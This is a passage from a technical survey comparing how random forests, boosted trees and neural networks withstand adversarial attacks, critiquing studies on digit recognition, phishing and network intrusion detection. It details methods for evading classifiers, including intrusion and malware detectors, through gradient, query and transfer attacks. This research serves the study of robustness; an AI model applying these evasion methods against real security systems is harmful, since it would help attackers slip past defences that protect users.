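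The mathematical guarantees for both attacks assume that the boundary, or the function g, is reasonably smooth. A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at right angles, and the corners can trap a search. In the three-tree example, raising only x₁ changes the label at an L2 distance of 0.11. As the direction turns towards x₂, the distance rises to 0.228 at 61 degrees, then falls to 0.202 at 81 degrees, where the path reaches the corner at (0.50, 0.60). A search that starts at a steep angle will probably settle at that corner, because any small change of direction from there increases the distance.

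If the model also returns scores, an attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses this for a simple random search on images. It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets all the pixels in it to either the lowest or the highest value the L-infinity budget allows. The attack keeps the change if it narrows the correct class's lead and undoes it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Even without gradients, the attack can outperform gradient-based white-box attacks on neural networks.

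The Square Attack suits trees less well in some respects. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional filters respond to patches of neighbouring pixels, but the columns of a crash record have no such arrangement. A tree ensemble's score also stays the same unless a change crosses a threshold, so many attempts give no information. Moving features to the edge of the budget each time makes a crossing more likely but can overshoot. If a tree is wrong only when a feature lies between 0.50 and 0.55, an attack that starts at 0.47 with a budget of 0.11 will try 0.36 and 0.58 and miss the error. Andriushchenko and Hein's Cube attack, an earlier random search designed for tree ensembles, changes a few features at a time without requiring them to form a square, but it also moves them to the edge of the budget.

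Query attacks have an advantage when a forest classifies images from hand-made features. They need only the forest's final prediction, so an attacker can alter the pixels and let the feature extractor and the forest process them as usual. The exact program and the leaf-tuple search would instead return HOG values that might not correspond to any image. On a real car, though, thousands of queries may be impractical if each one requires a separate drive past a sign.

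### How close the faster attacks come

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these attacks on the same gradient-boosted trees, using features rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the average L-infinity distance and the time per input. The datasets cover tumour measurements, handwritten digits, land cover and particle collisions, and none involves driving.

| Dataset | Exact program | Leaf-tuple search | Cube | HopSkipJump |
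|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 (0.01 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.530 (0.2 s) | 0.256 (0.07 s) |
| MNIST | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.029 (0.2 s) | 0.056 (4.4 s) | 0.117 (29 s) |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.036 (1.0 s) | 0.074 (0.2 s) |
| HIGGS | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.005 (0.9 s) | 0.012 (0.2 s) |

The leaf-tuple search found distances close to the exact minimum on three of the four datasets and about twice the minimum on MNIST. On HIGGS, it was tens of thousands of times faster than the exact method. The exact method's results for the three larger datasets are averages over 50 inputs, compared with 500 for the other attacks, so the ratios are approximate.

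The smallest attack was easier to compute exactly for random forests. In a separate test using the L2 norm, the exact program took at most about 30 seconds per input on each of nine datasets, and the leaf-tuple search came within 7% of the minimum distance on all nine. Researchers can therefore often calculate the minimum distance for forests of that size, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

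HopSkipJump's distances on the MNIST trees were more than eight times the minimum. Chen and colleagues found that 5,000 to 10,000 queries were enough for it to roughly match the distances of white-box attacks on a neural network that classified small photos of objects. Using HopSkipJump to compare a network with a tree ensemble could therefore overestimate the trees' robustness far more than the network's. Cube did better than HopSkipJump on the larger datasets and much worse on the breast cancer data, so a researcher who can't run the exact program has good reason to try several attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each input.

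## Why attacks that follow gradients fail on trees, and what that does not show

FGSM has no effect on a random forest. It shifts each input value by ε times the sign of the loss's slope, and inside any of the forest's boxes every slope is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the input doesn't change, however large ε is. PGD repeats the same step, so it returns its starting point. If that is a random point within ε of the input, the attack only adds random noise.

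This gives trees an advantage against some attackers. Most attacks on driving networks compute gradients, so attackers who have no other method can't attack a forest. The protection needs no special training and doesn't reduce accuracy or speed, whereas every defence that researchers tried on OpenPilot's distance estimates had drawbacks.

However, a zero gradient defeats one method of finding adversarial examples without making them rarer or farther from the original input. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested models on tabular data with two attacks. CAPGD relies purely on gradients, and the results table marks it "N/A" for random forests and XGBoost. CAA does not rely on gradients alone, and it caused losses that a test using only CAPGD would have missed. It cut a random forest's accuracy from 95.9% to 48.3% on one dataset, from 64.6% to 27.5% on a second, and from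 49.3% to 11.0% on a third.

Gradient masking is the general name for this problem, in which gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Many proposed defences for neural networks have caused it, on purpose or by accident. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can cause it. The defence can include a step that has no usable slope, which "shatters" the gradient. It can add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it can repeat calculations on the input so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

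*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) presents an attack technique for each of the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. These attacks circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. A forest resembles the shattered-gradient case, although it is not designed to hide its gradients.

### Measuring a slope with trial steps

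An attacker who can't calculate a slope can try to measure one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, introduced an attack that does this using only the model's confidence scores. The name stands for zeroth-order optimization, meaning optimization without derivatives. To estimate the slope for pixel i, the attacker queries the model twice, once with the pixel slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker:

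gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, h is the size of the trial step, and eᵢ means that only pixel i changes.

ZOO takes many queries. One network that Chen and colleagues attacked takes images with 268,203 values, so estimating a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries, two for each value. They therefore update one pixel or a small batch at a time, start with the pixels likely to matter most, and search for a change described by fewer numbers than the image has. On networks trained on small images, ZOO was about as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

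The proof that such methods work assumes that f is smooth, so that the estimate gets closer to the true slope as h shrinks. On a tree ensemble, a smaller h makes the estimate less useful, because the two queries are more likely to land in the same box. The three-tree forest from the previous section shows the effect. Its score at the input (0.47, 0.40) is +3, and raising x₁ by 0.11 changes the label.

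| Trial step h | Score at x₁ − h | Score at x₁ + h | Estimated slope for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| 0.03 | +3 | +1 | −33 |
| 0.05 | +3 | +1 | −20 |
| 0.11 | +3 | −1 | −18 |

The estimated slope for x₂ is zero at all four step sizes. With a step of 0.01, the attacker measures no slope along x₁ either, and so has no direction to follow. With a step of 0.05 on the same forest, the attacker learns that raising x₁ lowers the score, and following that direction leads to the adversarial example at 0.58. The estimates for x₁ also don't settle on a single value as the step size h changes, because they depend on which thresholds the step crosses.

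Large ensembles have many thresholds per feature, so even a small step h may cross one. ZOO can therefore succeed against some tree ensembles and fail against others for reasons that have little to do with their minimal adversarial distances. A report of ZOO's success rate on trees should at least give h and how far the attack moved the inputs.

### Borrowing a gradient from a network

In a transfer attack on a forest, the substitute can be a neural network, which has the gradient that FGSM and PGD need. An attacker who can query the forest can train the network to reproduce the forest's outputs.

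Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of model on MNIST digits, including a convolutional network, a linear classifier and a single decision tree, but no random forest. They measured how often digits altered to fool one model also fooled another. The tree was the easiest to fool. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered digits, depending on which model the attack was designed for, compared with 0.82% to 38.27% for the network. Digits altered to fool the linear classifier fooled the tree 87.42% of the time. A vote among all five models failed on up to 44.14% of the altered digits.

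These figures overstate the difference between the tree and the network. The attack designed for the tree changed the images by only about a tenth as much, in total, as the others did, so it was easier for the network to withstand. The FGSM budget was also large, at 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps out of 255. Background pixels in MNIST are black, and a tree may test whether one of them is slightly brighter than black. A change of 0.25 could flip the result of such a test whether or not the change was based on a network's gradient.

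Adversarial examples transferred less well between trees trained on different data than between linear classifiers. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this may be because trees have no gradient. Another possible explanation is that the tree attack made smaller changes to the inputs.

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the transfer of attacks to a random forest of 200 trees, which used 30 features to classify program files as malicious or harmless. A small network trained on the forest's labels was only 74.0% accurate on test files, compared with 88.2% for the forest.

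| Budget (ε), in standard deviations | Forest's errors under FGSM | Forest's errors under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

The forest already misclassified 11.8% of the unaltered files, and the table includes those errors. FGSM still raised the error rate by up to about 41 percentage points, using gradients from a mediocre imitation of the forest.

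PGD usually does more damage than FGSM in direct attacks on a network, but here it did less at every budget. Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD fits its changes too closely to the substitute network, but their data don't establish this. PGD's changes were about 21% smaller than FGSM's in L2, which could account for some of the gap. The study also reports a transfer score, defined as the success rate against the forest divided by the success rate against the substitute. Dividing the forest success rate by this score gives a success rate against the substitute of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, although the text says this rate rises with the budget.

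### Why a failed transfer is weak evidence

The result of a transfer attack depends on the substitute as well as the forest. Suppose an attacker runs FGSM on a substitute for the three-tree forest with a budget of 0.11. If the substitute's loss rises with both features, FGSM moves the input to (0.58, 0.51), where trees 1 and 3 change their votes and the attack succeeds. If the substitute's gradient has the wrong sign for x₁ near this input, FGSM moves it to (0.36, 0.51), where all three trees still vote +1, and the attack fails even though the forest's minimal adversarial distance is still 0.11.

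Neural networks can be poor substitutes for trees. When Papernot and colleagues trained networks to imitate other models by querying them, the networks matched 77% to 89% of the labels from the non-tree models but only 49% to 63% of the labels from the decision tree. They suggest that the tree's lack of a gradient could explain the difference. If so, the lack of a gradient not only blocks direct gradient attacks but also weakens the transfer attacks that researchers often use instead.

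A transferred attack that succeeds proves that the forest is vulnerable at that input, but if it fails, an attack designed for the forest might still work. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates of about 96% against both random forests and XGBoost on tabular data, attacking them directly with only black-box queries.

### A forest at 99.80% and a network at 81%

Studies of network intrusion detection often compare forests with neural networks, and some report large differences. In *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Ibraheem, Sanni-Akintunde and colleagues (2026) trained a forest of 100 trees and a neural network with four hidden layers on CICIDS2017, a public collection of normal and malicious network traffic. The abstract gives the forest's accuracy as 99.80%, "which shows its effectiveness against adversarial attacks" such as FGSM and PGD. The network's accuracy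 of 81% is presented there as a sign of vulnerability.

In their results section, Ibraheem and colleagues present both numbers as ordinary test accuracy. They write that FGSM and PGD had a minimal impact on the forest and significantly reduced the network's performance, but they give no separate figures for accuracy under attack. The gap of nearly 19 points may therefore have existed before any attack.

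They also don't explain how they made attack inputs for the forest. They state no perturbation budget and no source for the gradients, and they used adversarial inputs in training as well. Two procedures would fit their description:

- They may have computed the inputs on the neural network and given them to the forest. The forest then faced a transfer attack, while the network faced an attack designed for it.
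- They may have run software that treated the forest's gradient as zero. FGSM would then have returned the original inputs, and the forest's accuracy would have stayed at exactly 99.80%.

Neither would show that the forest is more robust than the network. Ibraheem and colleagues warn that related traffic may be in both the training and test data, and that using only three features may have made the forest look more robust than it is. They also chart the ten most important features, which is hard to reconcile with a model that used three.

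*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), another study of intrusion detection, explains its method more openly. Because the forest has no gradient to follow, the researchers ran FGSM and PGD on a convolutional network and gave the same altered inputs to the forest. Readers can therefore interpret the forest's score as resistance to attacks transferred from that network.

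### Zero success with ZOO, near-total success with a genetic search

In *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, Sirait and Triwinarko compared a random forest with XGBoost on traffic from internet-connected devices. Their results show how much the choice of attack matters, but not whether trees are more robust than neural networks, because they tested no neural network. For each model, they took 1,000 malicious traffic records that the model classified correctly and tried to make it classify them as normal.

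They prepared two versions of the data. The first used one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own 0-or-1 column, and left numeric features in their original units. The second numbered the categories and rescaled every feature by its standard deviation.

| Attack | Forest, one-hot | Forest, rescaled | XGBoost, one-hot | XGBoost, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, targeted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
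| ZOO, untargeted | 0% | 5% | 0.5% | 80% |
| Genetic search, targeted | 0% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

Sirait and Triwinarko interpret the top row as strong resistance to ZOO. But in all four cases the average change to the records was 0.0000, so ZOO had left the records as they were and the models never received an altered input. Larger update steps and more iterations made no difference, as expected if the estimated slopes were zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. The table of attack settings omits the trial step h, the setting most likely to matter.

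The jump from 0% to 80% in the untargeted results has to come from how the attack ran, not from the models' robustness. Sirait and Triwinarko attribute it to the untargeted attack's easier goal, but their models have only two classes. Any wrong label for a malicious record is therefore "normal", so the targeted and untargeted goals are the same.

The genetic search works without gradients. It keeps a population of 40 altered versions of each record, scores them by how far they lower the model's confidence in the correct class, and combines and randomly changes the better ones for up to 100 generations. On the rescaled data, it fooled the forest almost every time. A study that stopped after targeted ZOO would have reported the same forest as perfectly robust.

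The forest's 0% on one-hot data may partly reflect a much smaller effective budget. Each change was limited to 0.1 in both versions, which on rescaled data was a tenth of a standard deviation. On one-hot data, moving a 0-or-1 column by 0.1 can't cross a threshold at 0.5, and moving a count of bytes by 0.1 rarely crosses any threshold. The smaller budget doesn't fully explain the result, since XGBoost failed every time on the one-hot data. The average change recorded for the forest there was also 0.183, above the study's own limit.

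### Replacing the end of a network with a forest

If a missing gradient stops an attack, adding a random forest to a neural network might protect the network. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an image network as usual, then replaced its last layers with a random forest trained on the output of the remaining layers. They compared each layer's output for original and attacked images, and cut the network just before the layer where the difference grew sharply.

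They knew about the work on gradient masking and argued that an attacker can recover a hidden gradient, but that a forest has none to recover. The hybrids lost 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives attack success rates for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and one trained on MNIST. Each cell gives the rate for the original network, then the rate for the hybrid.

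| Attack | AlexNet | VGG-16 | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at the model itself | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, computed on the original network | 100% → 4.8% | 100% → 9.7% | 100% → 4.4% |
| ZOO | 89.7% → 5.4% | 86.8% → 3.6% | 98.9% → 0.9% |
| FGSM, computed on a separate substitute | 47.2% → 44.9% | 70.3% → 69.7% | 45.7% → 43.1% |

The hybrids did very well against attacks that needed their gradient or an estimate of it. They did almost no better than the original networks against the substitute attack, which took its gradient from another model. The budgets were 0.1 for the photos and 0.4 for the digits. If the hybrids had far fewer adversarial examples within those budgets, they should have improved against the substitute attack too.

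The low transfer rates in the second row have a simpler explanation. Ding and colleagues set the attack's safety margin to zero, so it stopped as soon as the original network predicted the target class. An image that only just fools one model can easily fail to fool another with a slightly different boundary. They also counted an attack as successful only if the hybrid predicted the attacker's target class, not just any wrong class.

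They also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels. The AlexNet hybrid required a larger L2 change than the original network (5.87 compared with 4.58), and the VGG-16 hybrid hardly differed from its original. The MNIST hybrid required a smaller change (11.1 compared with 16.6), which would make it less robust. Each run had at most 100 steps, so a longer search could have found smaller distances.

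### An attack designed for the hybrid

Cohen and Giryes, in *Simple Post-Training Robustness using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, kept the whole network and placed a forest after it. Their system makes 256 random variations of each image by changing its colours, adding blur or noise, and rotating or shifting it. The network scores every variation, and a forest of 1,000 trees predicts the label from those scores. They trained the forest on scores from both original and attacked images.

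They also attacked the system in ways that took its design into account. Their A-PGD attack averages the network's gradients over the random variations, much as a printed attack averages over viewing angles, but does not require knowledge of the forest. A second attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which replaces the part of a model that has no gradient with a smooth approximation when computing how to change the input. The attack on lidar used a similar method to get past the step that sorts points into cells. According to the 2021 version of their paper, Cohen and Giryes trained a six-layer network to imitate the forest, attached it to the original network and followed the gradient through both.

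The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. The middle column shows a version that adds up the scores for the 256 variations without a forest.

| Attack | Variations only | Variations and forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.68% | 93.76% |
| PGD on the network alone | 72.76% | 77.88% |
| A-PGD | 5.12% | 5.48% |
| BPDA | 8.40% | 8.80% |

Ordinary PGD reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0% and left the defended system at 77.88%, but an attack designed for the system reduced it to 5.48%. Under both adaptive attacks, the forest added less than half a percentage point to the accuracy that the random variations achieved alone. Cohen and Giryes accept that the system's robustness seems to come from gradient masking.

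The result also shows that an attacker does not need a forest to have a gradient. A direction that usually makes the forest's answer worse is enough, and a model that imitates the forest can supply one. Cohen and Giryes state that the same technique can estimate the masked gradients in the hybrid built by Ding and colleagues, but they did not run that attack. The hybrid's 0% attack success rate therefore still comes from an attack that could not work as designed, and no adaptive test accompanies it.

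Cohen and Giryes still recommend their system, partly because a defender could keep the forest secret and retrain it often. Their experiment gives little support for this, since an attack with no knowledge of the forest (A-PGD) did slightly more damage on CIFAR-10 than one with full knowledge (BPDA).

They also combined the forest with an adversarially trained network. This system scored 82.8% under BPDA, while the network alone scored 84.0%, so the forest did not help. Both figures are probably too high, because BPDA ran for only ten steps. Under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, the network alone scored 71.84%.

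Cohen and Giryes ran a ten-step version of the Square Attack on the complete system. The hybrid without adversarial training had 89.2% accuracy under this attack, which they count as robustness to black-box attacks. But the adversarially trained network had 89.6% accuracy under the same attack, higher than its 86.64% on unaltered images. The attack evidently did very little, and they may have tested it on a different sample.

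Neither hybrid study used driving data, but some of the pedestrian detectors described earlier have a similar structure, in which a boosted forest makes the final decision from a network's features. An attacker could try to train a small network to imitate the forest and compute gradients through it back to the pixels. Testing such a detector only with attacks whose gradients cannot get past the forest would not show that it is robust.

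## Neural networks and tree ensembles measured on the same task

Results differ on whether neural networks or tree ensembles are more robust when both are attacked on the same task. On handwritten digits, tree ensembles were the least robust. On network traffic, one experiment found that a random forest's performance collapsed under a tiny change that a neural network mostly withstood, while another found that random forests and boosted trees were more robust than two neural networks. The experiments differ in their input features, in what the attacker may change and in how hard the researchers attacked each model.

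### Handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues, who devised the exact attack on tree ensembles, also ran an early and detailed comparison. They trained several kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, using each image's 784 greyscale pixels directly as features. From 1,990 test images, they picked 100 that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would flip its predicted label. They measured the size of the change in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, and in L1, which adds up the absolute changes.

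| Model | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 80 trees | 0.20% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), 1,000 trees | 0.25% | Exact |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best effort |
| Shallow network of linear pieces | 0.20% | Exact |
| Support vector machine | 0.25% | Best effort |
| Two linear classifiers | 1.5% each | Exact |

The forest and the boosted trees were the easiest to evade in all four norms, and negligible L1 or L2 changes were enough to evade them. The support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the classes, was apparently the hardest to evade. Accuracy did not predict this order, since error rates of 0.20% and 0.25% differ by only one image, with four wrong in one case and five in the other.

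The comparison has several weaknesses. The network was tiny by current standards, with hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units. The researchers tuned every model's settings on the test set, so the error rates are lower than they would be on new images. The attacks were also unequal, because gradient descent on a network may miss smaller changes that an exact attack would find. The network could therefore be easier to evade than it looked.

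The shallow network is a partial check on that last problem. It computes 30 weighted sums of the pixels for each digit and compares the largest sum for each, which is simple enough for an exact attack. The distances needed to evade it were very similar to those for the three-layer network, and it was also harder to evade than the trees. Unequal attacks therefore can't account for the whole result, though both networks were small and the task had only two classes.

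The trees' ranking also depended on how they were trained. When Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on altered digits as well as original ones, the new model was harder to evade than the support vector machine under the L0 norm, but easier to evade than the ordinary boosted trees under the other three norms.

In 2020, an attack that uses only a model's decisions provided further evidence that forests can be even easier to evade than single support vector machines or ensembles of them. This held for both white-box and black-box attackers. The result contradicted a common view that combining classifiers makes them more robust.

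*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also reports that random forests were easier to fool than convolutional networks in a transfer experiment on MNIST. Digits altered to fool one convolutional network were shown to 100 other convolutional networks and 100 random forests. On average, an altered digit fooled 74% of the forests and only 8% of the networks. The gap is striking because attacks usually transfer best between similar models. The number of networks an altered digit fooled was also practically unrelated to the number of forests it fooled, so testing an attack's transfer between networks would have revealed little about its effect on forests.

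### Why ordinary trees can be brittle

The usual training algorithm chooses the split that leaves the purest groups, without considering how close the training examples lie to the threshold. Suppose ten images of speed-limit signs, five of "50" and five of "80", have two features:

- On feature A, the 50s lie between 0.45 and 0.49 and the 80s between 0.51 and 0.55.
- On feature B, four of the 50s lie between 0.10 and 0.20 and the 80s between 0.80 and 0.90, but the fifth 50 lies among the 80s.

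A threshold of 0.50 on feature A separates the classes perfectly, so the split's Gini impurity is 0. The same threshold on feature B leaves one sign in the wrong group, for an average impurity of 0.17. The algorithm therefore chooses A. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can make the resulting tree misclassify all ten signs. A tree that split on B would classify nine of the ten correctly, with or without the attack.

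Trees can also depend on only a few features. In the digits benchmark, the linear classifier trained to favour few pixels was significantly more brittle than the one that spread its weights. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to large weights on particular pixels, where a small change has a large effect. A tree that tests four pixels on the way to a leaf has a similar weakness, because an attacker may need to change only one of them.

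This second explanation fits L0 attacks best. Under L-infinity, the attacker can change every feature at once, but has fewer small effects to combine if the model ignores most features. The trees were still the least robust under L-infinity, which suggests that narrow gaps around thresholds mattered too.

In their 2019 study of robust decision trees, Chen and colleagues varied the depth and number of boosted trees. At every depth they tested, ordinary trees were much less robust than those trained for robustness. Reducing the depth also greatly lowered accuracy when the ensemble had few trees.

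### When averaging helps

Averaging many trees can make an attack harder, but how much harder depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Suppose 99 trees with equal votes each test a different feature, and each threshold is 0.02 from the input's value for that feature. An attacker has to flip 50 trees to change the majority.

| Norm | Smallest change for one tree | Smallest change for 99 trees |
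|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 feature | 50 features |
| L2 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| L-infinity | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under L-infinity, the forest is no harder to attack than a single tree, because the attacker can move all 50 features at once. Averaging can help under this norm if the trees' thresholds are at different distances from the input, or if fooling different trees requires moving the same feature in opposite directions. Averaging helps little under any norm if most trees depend on the same threshold.

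The trees in an ensemble therefore have to fail on different inputs. This fits Hsu and colleagues' earlier finding that trees tend to resist adversarial examples better the more they differ from the tree the examples were made to fool. The rank correlation was positive on all six of their datasets and above 0.7 on four. On the other two, some trees that made the same predictions as the attacked tree on ordinary data still resisted many of its adversarial examples. But each example targeted a single tree, so the correlations don't show how well a forest would withstand an attack on its combined vote.

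### Phishing pages and network flows

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey tested a random forest and XGBoost on four security datasets, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on two of them. One dataset describes possible phishing web pages using 48 features, such as URL length. The other three describe network traffic with 43, 10 and 83 features.

They rescaled each feature by its standard deviation and tested ten budgets from 0 to 0.30. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over that range:

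RI = (1 / 0.30) × ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to 0.30

A model whose accuracy stays at 0.98 throughout has an index of 0.98, while one whose accuracy falls steadily from 0.98 to 0 has an index of 0.49.

| Dataset | Model | Unattacked accuracy | FGSM | PGD | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Network | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | – | – | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
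| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | – | – | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network | 0.774 | 0.692 | 0.733 | – | – | – |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | – | – | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | – | – | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | – | – | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | – | – | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | – | – | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
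| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | – | – | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost has an index of 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under the Square Attack. ZOO failed even though, with 48 features, it made 980 queries per input at each budget, compared with 150 for the Square Attack. Giving ZOO up to ten times as many steps didn't lower XGBoost's index. The gap between the two attacks was similar on all four datasets and in repeated runs with five random seeds.

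By each model's lowest index, the forest ranks first on the phishing data (0.793), followed by the network (0.610) and XGBoost (0.362). On UNSW-NB15, the network ranks first (0.692), followed by XGBoost (0.299) and the forest (0.184). Neither the claim that trees are more robust than networks nor the claim that forests are more robust than boosted trees holds on both datasets.

The network and the trees can't be ranked from the table, even within one dataset, because no attack was used on both. The researchers used only gradient attacks on the network, reasoning that these are strictly stronger than black-box attacks when gradients are available. Gradient attacks do use more knowledge of the model, but a particular one can still be weak. Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. FGSM used the whole budget in one step and did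 more damage. In a separate test on UNSW-NB15, raising PGD's step to 0.10 cut the network's index from 0.761 to 0.674, below the 0.713 for FGSM in that test.

The black-box attacks on the trees covered only 300 test examples, or 120 for HopSkipJump, and Rajhans and Khawarey expect larger query budgets to lower the scores further. None of the attacks had to produce a valid web page or traffic record.

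Retraining changed the order again. The researchers enlarged the training data by 25% with examples altered by the Square Attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while the forest's fell from 0.769 to 0.720. (The starting values differ slightly from those in the main table.) Much of the original difference between the two on phishing pages therefore came from how they were trained. On UNSW-NB15, the forest improved from 0.184 to 0.340. For the network, training on FGSM examples raised the index by about 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered accuracy on unattacked data by 2 to 4%.

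Rajhans and Khawarey also measured whether attacks change the explanations analysts rely on, which assign each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. ZOO hardly changed XGBoost's predictions but shifted these shares. By the researchers' stability index, the forest's explanations were more stable than XGBoost's on all four datasets under ZOO, but not consistently under the Square Attack. The index measures each model's shift relative to that model's own maximum, so it can't show which model's explanations changed more in absolute terms.

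### Opposite results in intrusion detection

The forest did very badly in an experiment that Raj and colleagues report in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used more than 1.2 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices to train the forest, a recurrent network (LSTM), and a network that they call a CNN, although it consists of six fully connected layers. They attacked the forest with changes computed on the CNN. The table shows the results for FGSM.

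| Budget (standard deviations) | "CNN" | LSTM | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| 0.10 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |

The attacks on the networks were designed with full knowledge of those networks, while the forest faced only a transferred attack, so the attack setup can't explain why the forest did worse. Raj and colleagues attribute the result to the forest's thresholds, which a small change can cross. That may be part of the reason, but oddly, the forest's accuracy dropped sharply at the smallest attack budget and then stayed the same as the budget grew tenfold. Benign traffic makes up 26.9% of the test records, so the forest was probably labelling almost everything benign.

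The forest's inputs, which included an identification code for each flow and the time it was recorded, may be responsible. Attacks in laboratory datasets often run at set times, so a forest can reach 99.98% by learning the schedule. Shifting the time by a hundredth of a standard deviation could then move a record outside the period when its attack ran. A mistake in rescaling the inputs could also make the forest give the same answer for every record. A test without the time and identification code would help distinguish these explanations.

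Zaro, in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed such fields and found the opposite order. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Zaro used the same black-box attack on all four models: a forest of 100 trees, XGBoost with 300 trees, a small convolutional network and a small transformer. The attack, SimBA, raises or lowers one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the model's estimate that the traffic is malicious. The table gives the share of malicious flows that each model still detected when its alarm threshold was set to flag about 1% of benign flows.

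| Model | Unattacked | SimBA, budget 0.2 | SimBA, budget 0.5 | White-box PGD, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | – |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% | – |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 82.4% |

An attacker can roughly double a typical feature with a budget of 0.2 and multiply it by about five with a budget of 0.5. A search of the trees' thresholds did little more damage than SimBA, and an exact search confirmed that almost no flow could evade the tree ensembles within these limits. SimBA did more damage than PGD to both networks, although the two attacks used different samples of flows. SimBA's greater damage weakens the argument that gradient attacks are enough to test a network.

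However, the attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features. Zaro reasoned that attackers control what their own computers send but not how the victim's computer replies, and left the replies and several protocol fields fixed. Many of the trees' splits may use the fixed features, in which case the attacker could not affect those splits. Zaro offers this as a plausible explanation but didn't test it. Retraining all four models on only the 42 changeable features would be one way to test it.

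The result held in several other checks. Most of the altered flows were inconsistent, for example because the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and duration, but recalculating the dependent features made little difference. On a second dataset, the forest and XGBoost detected at least 99.1% of flows under the strongest attack with a budget of up to 0.2, compared with 96.3% for the convolutional network. On the first dataset, when the test traffic came from later in each recording than the training traffic, the forest detected 98.5%, XGBoost 98.2% and the convolutional network 80.3%.

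How well a model resisted altered versions of known attacks was a poor predictor of how well it detected new ones. Zaro left each of six attack families out of training in turn and measured the share of its flows that each model detected. On average, the forest detected 76.2%, XGBoost 40.2%, the convolutional network 25.8% and the transformer 22.8%, although XGBoost had matched the forest on altered attacks.

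### Messages inside a car

The comparison closest to driving concerns intrusion detection on the CAN bus. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) compared a neural network of four 16-unit layers with several tree-based models. These included extra trees, an ensemble similar to a random forest that chooses its splits more randomly. The models classified each message using only its eight data bytes. The dataset contained more than three and a half hours of traffic from a real vehicle on a test stand.

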